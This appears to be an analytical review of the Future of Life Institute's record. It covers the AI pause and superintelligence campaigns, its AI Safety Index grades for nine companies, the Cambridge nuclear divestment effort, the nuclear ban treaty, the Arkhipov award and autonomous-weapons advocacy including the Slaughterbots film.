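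By March 2023, six years after Asilomar, FLI was citing the principles mainly as a standard that the industry had failed to meet. That month it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted principle 20, which says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and complained that this was not happening.

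In 2025 FLI went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in gives the public a say that it did not have in 2017. More than 100,000 people have signed the call.

### Grading the companies

FLI has also graded leading AI companies on safety since November 2024. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers nine companies. Seven outside experts graded them in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. The index's section on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very advanced AI, resembles principle 21, but the index does not measure compliance with the Asilomar Principles.

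| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Four companies fell and only Meta rose. FLI writes in the report that no company scored above C- on existential safety, but the best grade in its table is D+.

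The clearest case of a signatory falling short is Musk, who owns xAI. He helped pay for the conference and gave most of the money for the first grants round. The index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It also found that the company has no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about releasing a model. In 2026, xAI did not return FLI's survey for the first time since the first edition.

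The reviewers' most serious finding about the leading companies was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems came close to specified dangers. Anthropic, for instance, replaced its promise with one to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. This does not strictly breach principle 5, which calls for cooperation, not unilateral restraint. But if each company's safety standards depend on those of its rivals, one company that cuts corners gives the rest a reason to follow, which is the kind of race the principle was meant to prevent.

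The companies have made some moves towards cooperation. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. FLI says these offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies, in both the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Alexander had noticed part of the difficulty in 2017. The Asilomar attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good contacts in their own governments, and they realised that they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. He asked readers of his blog for introductions.

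FLI is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. One of them, Stuart Russell, held a first-round grant and helped to organise the Asilomar conference. Of the ten indicators on information sharing, one records whether a company answered FLI's survey and another records whether it endorsed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. With equal weights, these two would make up about a thirtieth of the overall score, too little to explain the low grades. Anyone can check the companies' published policies, which are firmer evidence of the retreat from pause commitments than any grade.

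Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), because customers can then add their own safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's low score, but it hardly explains its F on existential safety. For that grade, the reviewers looked for a strategy and found that Mistral's leaders tended to play down the risk.

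Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and noted that more than half had answered the survey. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, compared with five of eight for the previous edition in December. When Fortune (2025) asked him about the poor grades in that earlier edition, he blamed a lack of regulation, but the Asilomar Principles had not called for any.

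## Campaigns on nuclear and autonomous weapons

In 2016 and 2017, FLI supported a treaty banning nuclear weapons and called for another on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. The first success it reported was a vote by the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### The Cambridge pension fund

In 2016 FLI began campaigning for nuclear divestment, or withdrawing investments from companies that make nuclear weapons. It argued that divestment takes money from these companies and, more importantly, stigmatizes their work. Tegmark cited land mines and cluster bombs as a precedent, saying that American firms had largely stopped making them because of social pressure.

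Lucas Perry, FLI's project coordinator, described the campaign in *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* (2016). Perry and Tegmark met the mayor, Denise Simmons, on 19 January after a single email to her, and helped to draft a resolution. They wrote a 207-page report on the city's investments and possible replacements, and encouraged residents to speak at the council meeting on 21 March. The council passed the resolution unanimously, and Simmons announced the result at a conference on nuclear weapons at MIT on 2 April.

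FLI wrote in its annual report for 2016 that the council had "unanimously voted to divest their $1 billion pension fund". It also listed $1 billion "committed to nuclear divestment" among the year's headline numbers. But $1 billion was roughly the size of the whole fund, which the Cambridge Retirement Board (2016) valued at $1.143 billion that November. Tegmark estimated that only about 2% of the holdings were problematic. If he meant 2% by value, those holdings were worth about $23 million.

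The council could not order the fund to sell even that much. The campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb (2016) published the full text of the order, which has three parts:

- The council went on record as opposing investment of the pension fund in nuclear weapons makers.
- It asked the city manager to organise a public forum on divestment.
- It asked the city manager to work with the pension board "to ensure divestment" and to report back.

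The board made the investment decisions and was independent of the city under Massachusetts law. The state's Appeals Court had confirmed this principle in *Everett Retirement Board v. Board of Assessors of Everett* (Kass, 1985), a dispute over another board's budget. Perry accurately described the council as "recommending" divestment in the text of his article, but his headline and FLI's annual report left out this qualification.

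Tegmark and Perry took their case to the board on 12 September 2016 (Cambridge Retirement Board, *Minutes*, 2016). According to a fuller extract, the board's *Agenda Item #11*, Tegmark offered to analyse the portfolio for free and said the board could start gradually, with the firms most directly involved. The chairman replied that the board had a legal duty to maximise returns for its members and could not tell its fund managers which stocks to buy or avoid. Another speaker worried that other groups would ask the board to exclude other kinds of companies, and preferred a clear ban from the state legislature, like the one on tobacco. The extract records no vote.

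The board would also have needed to satisfy the state's pension regulator. In neighbouring Somerville, the pension board moved $9.2 million, or 4.5% of its investments, out of fossil fuels in 2017. Shemkus reports in *Massachusetts bill would free local retirement systems to divest from fossil fuels* that the regulator told Somerville to reverse the move, at first on procedural grounds, and later prohibited fossil fuel divestment altogether, arguing that avoiding a whole class of investments breached the board's duty to its members. The regulator might have been more lenient about a handful of weapons makers, but its position was known before the Cambridge vote. In June 2015, the Somerville board had received a letter questioning whether it could legally even seek bids for a fossil-free investment.

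There is no sign that the Cambridge board carried out the council's request. In December 2019 a campaigner told the Cambridge Retirement Board (2019) about a bill that would let local pension funds divest from fossil fuels. Activists were still seeking a state law on weapons in November 2025. *Massachusetts Should Divest from Armageddon* (Harrison, 2025) asked legislators to require public pension funds to divest from makers of weapons of mass destruction. The weapons bill had only reached a committee hearing by then.

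In its 2016 report, FLI promised to expand the divestment campaign in 2017. Perry hoped to take it to new universities, institutions and cities, and FLI was developing an app that would let people check their mutual funds for nuclear weapons companies. However, divestment does not appear in FLI's podcast or newsletter reviewing 2017, or among the accomplishments in that year's annual report.

FLI continued some of its work on divestment. The City of Cambridge (2018) advertised a forum on the subject for 27 January 2018, listing FLI among the sponsors and Perry as a speaker on individual portfolios. This may have been the forum the council had requested 22 months earlier. The programme covered the treaty banning nuclear weapons, personal savings and the state legislature, but included no report on the Cambridge pension fund.

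### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

In FLI's podcast at the end of 2016, Tegmark called an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia the greatest threat to the world in 2017. He also saw some hope, because Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin were both signalling that they wanted better relations. If that led to serious cuts in nuclear arms, Tegmark said, 2017 would be "the best year for nuclear weapons we've had in a long, long time".

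A year later he wrote in the annual report of a "growing specter of nuclear war", which he blamed on hostile rhetoric and a new arms race between the United States, Russia and North Korea. He did not mention his earlier hope. It had been conditional, so it was not exactly a failed prediction, but a reader of the second review would not learn how much his outlook had changed. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* was gloomier, calling world security "as dangerous as it has been since World War II" in a warning quoted in *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018).

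In October 2016 UN members voted to begin negotiating a ban on nuclear weapons, and early in 2017 FLI started working with the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that had led the effort. FLI's main contribution was an open letter from scientists supporting the negotiations, which it presented to delegates in March with about 3,000 signatures. More than 3,700 people from over 100 countries eventually signed, including Stephen Hawking and former US defence secretary William Perry. FLI counted 31 Nobel laureates among them in its annual report, while Kumar counted 30 in the newsletter. In June FLI also showed delegates a five-minute video of statements from signatories.

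On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with one against and one abstaining. Countries that join the treaty promise never to develop or host nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that year for its work on the treaty.

FLI credited ICAN with leading the campaign, and Ariel Conn said in the podcast that FLI "did what we could to help". This modest account seems right, because the UN had agreed to negotiate before FLI and ICAN began working together, and the vote was so lopsided that it would almost certainly have passed without the scientists' letter. The letter more likely helped by attracting publicity, including a mention in *The New York Times*.

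By the time of FLI's 2017 annual report, 53 countries had signed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and three had ratified it. It came into force in January 2021, and by late 2025 it had 74 full members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations, and none has joined, so the treaty does not legally bind any of them. The United States, Britain and France said on the day it was adopted that they did not intend ever to join.

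FLI valued the treaty for stigmatising nuclear arsenals and had never expected it to eliminate them quickly. Kumar compared it to the ban on land mines, which she credited with pushing the superpowers to cut their stocks. The comparison is imperfect because armies could replace mines with other weapons, whereas nuclear-armed governments regard their arsenals as the basis of their security. There is also little sign so far of the effect FLI hoped for. Harrison described a renewed arms race between the great powers when he testified three months before New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026.

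### The Arkhipov award

FLI also helped organise a conference at MIT in May 2017 on reducing the nuclear threat. In October it presented the first Future of Life Award, which honours people who did humanity a great service without proper recognition at the time. The award went to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who had died in 1998.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships were hunting the submarine Arkhipov was serving on. The captain thought the submarine was under attack and wanted to fire a nuclear weapon at the ships. Arkhipov, who could veto the launch, refused his consent. Historians know the story largely from what people on board later recalled, and nobody can be certain how close the captain came to firing. Kumar (2017), in *FLI October, 2017 Newsletter*, wrote that Arkhipov had "single-handedly prevented nuclear war", but FLI wrote in its annual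 report that he had "arguably saved the world".

Tegmark presented $50,000 to Arkhipov's daughter Elena and grandson Sergei at a ceremony in London, 55 years after the incident. Elena said her father had never considered what he did heroic and "always thought that he did what he had to do". The prize money was about as much as FLI had spent on all its separately listed nuclear projects in 2016. *The Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and *The Atlantic* covered the award, which brought a little-known case to a wide audience.

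### Open letters and the UN's group of experts

FLI's campaign against autonomous weapons began with an open letter in 2015, which it organised with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh. According to Kumar, more than 3,700 AI researchers and 20,000 other people signed it.

In 2016, governments decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The group would meet in 2017 and report to the annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. It had no mandate to negotiate a ban, so Tegmark was wrong to say in the 2016 podcast that the UN had just "decided to start negotiations on the possibility of banning lethal autonomous weapons". FLI gave a more accurate account in its annual report a few months later, and in January 2018 it still described negotiations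 as something it hoped to bring about.

FLI also became more confident about its influence on the decision. On its web page for 2016, FLI wrote that the 2015 letter "was mentioned as a contributing factor", but did not say who had mentioned it. In the annual report, it wrote simply that the letter had contributed. Richard Mallah, who had worked on an ethics report from the engineering association IEEE, said only that the report "may have influenced" the decision. The letter may well have helped, but governments had agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held their first informal talks in 2014, a year before FLI published the letter.

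In August 2017, with FLI's support, Walsh led a second letter, from the heads of AI and robotics companies to the governments taking part in the UN talks. FLI counted more than 130 signatories from 26 countries in its annual report, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. The signatories warned that autonomous weapons could become "the third revolution in warfare" and regretted that the experts' first meeting, planned for that month, had been cancelled because some countries had not paid their contributions.

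### *Slaughterbots*

When the experts finally met in November 2017, Russell showed diplomats *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute film he had made with FLI, at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The film opens with a salesman at a product launch demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a person's face and kills with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. At the end, Russell warns that the technology already exists in basic form and that there is little time left to stop it.

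The film spread quickly online, and FLI gave three figures for its audience in about two months:

| Source | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 21 December 2017 | Over 40 million |
| Newsletter | 18 January 2018 | Over 35 million |
| Annual report | Probably February 2018 | Around 60 million |

The newsletter probably used an older count, since the total can't have fallen. All three figures combine views from several platforms, some of which count a view after only a few seconds, so the number of people who watched the whole film will be much lower. The film accounted for nearly all of the 63 million views that FLI reported for its videos in 2017. An accompanying website had over 200,000 visitors in its first month and a half. The film was part of FLI's wider move into outreach that year.

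The best-known criticism came from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear Slaughterbots*, an article for the IEEE's magazine, he accepted that such drones were technically feasible but thought the film's scenario far-fetched. He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction or fail to keep them away from terrorists. He also thought people would develop effective defences, which are missing from the film.

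Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied to Scharre with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, which Kumar featured in the January newsletter. They called him an important contributor to the debate but disagreed with him about the danger. They argued mainly that autonomous weapons could kill as many people as weapons of mass destruction do. A thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them, but a few people can launch as many weapons as they can afford if the weapons need no human supervision.

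The war in Ukraine has since given some support to both sides of the argument about scale. Ukraine and Russia have each built small attack drones in enormous numbers, which makes mass production seem much more plausible than it did in 2017. But people still steer most of these drones, and both armies have found partial defences, such as jamming their signals and hanging nets over roads. Neither army has shown that it could defend a city against the autonomous swarms in the film, so the argument remains open.

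### The talks up to November 2026

In the podcast looking back on 2017, Aguirre said that even a small group of committed people could make a difference on autonomous weapons, and hoped that 2018 would be a turning point, which it was not. The governments in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement that nearly all the others want. In 2019 they adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles. Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to four, but its resolutions do not bind governments either.

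In November 2023 the governments in the convention also gave their group of experts a new mandate to work out elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature" and report in 2026. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, 13 years after they first took up the subject. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
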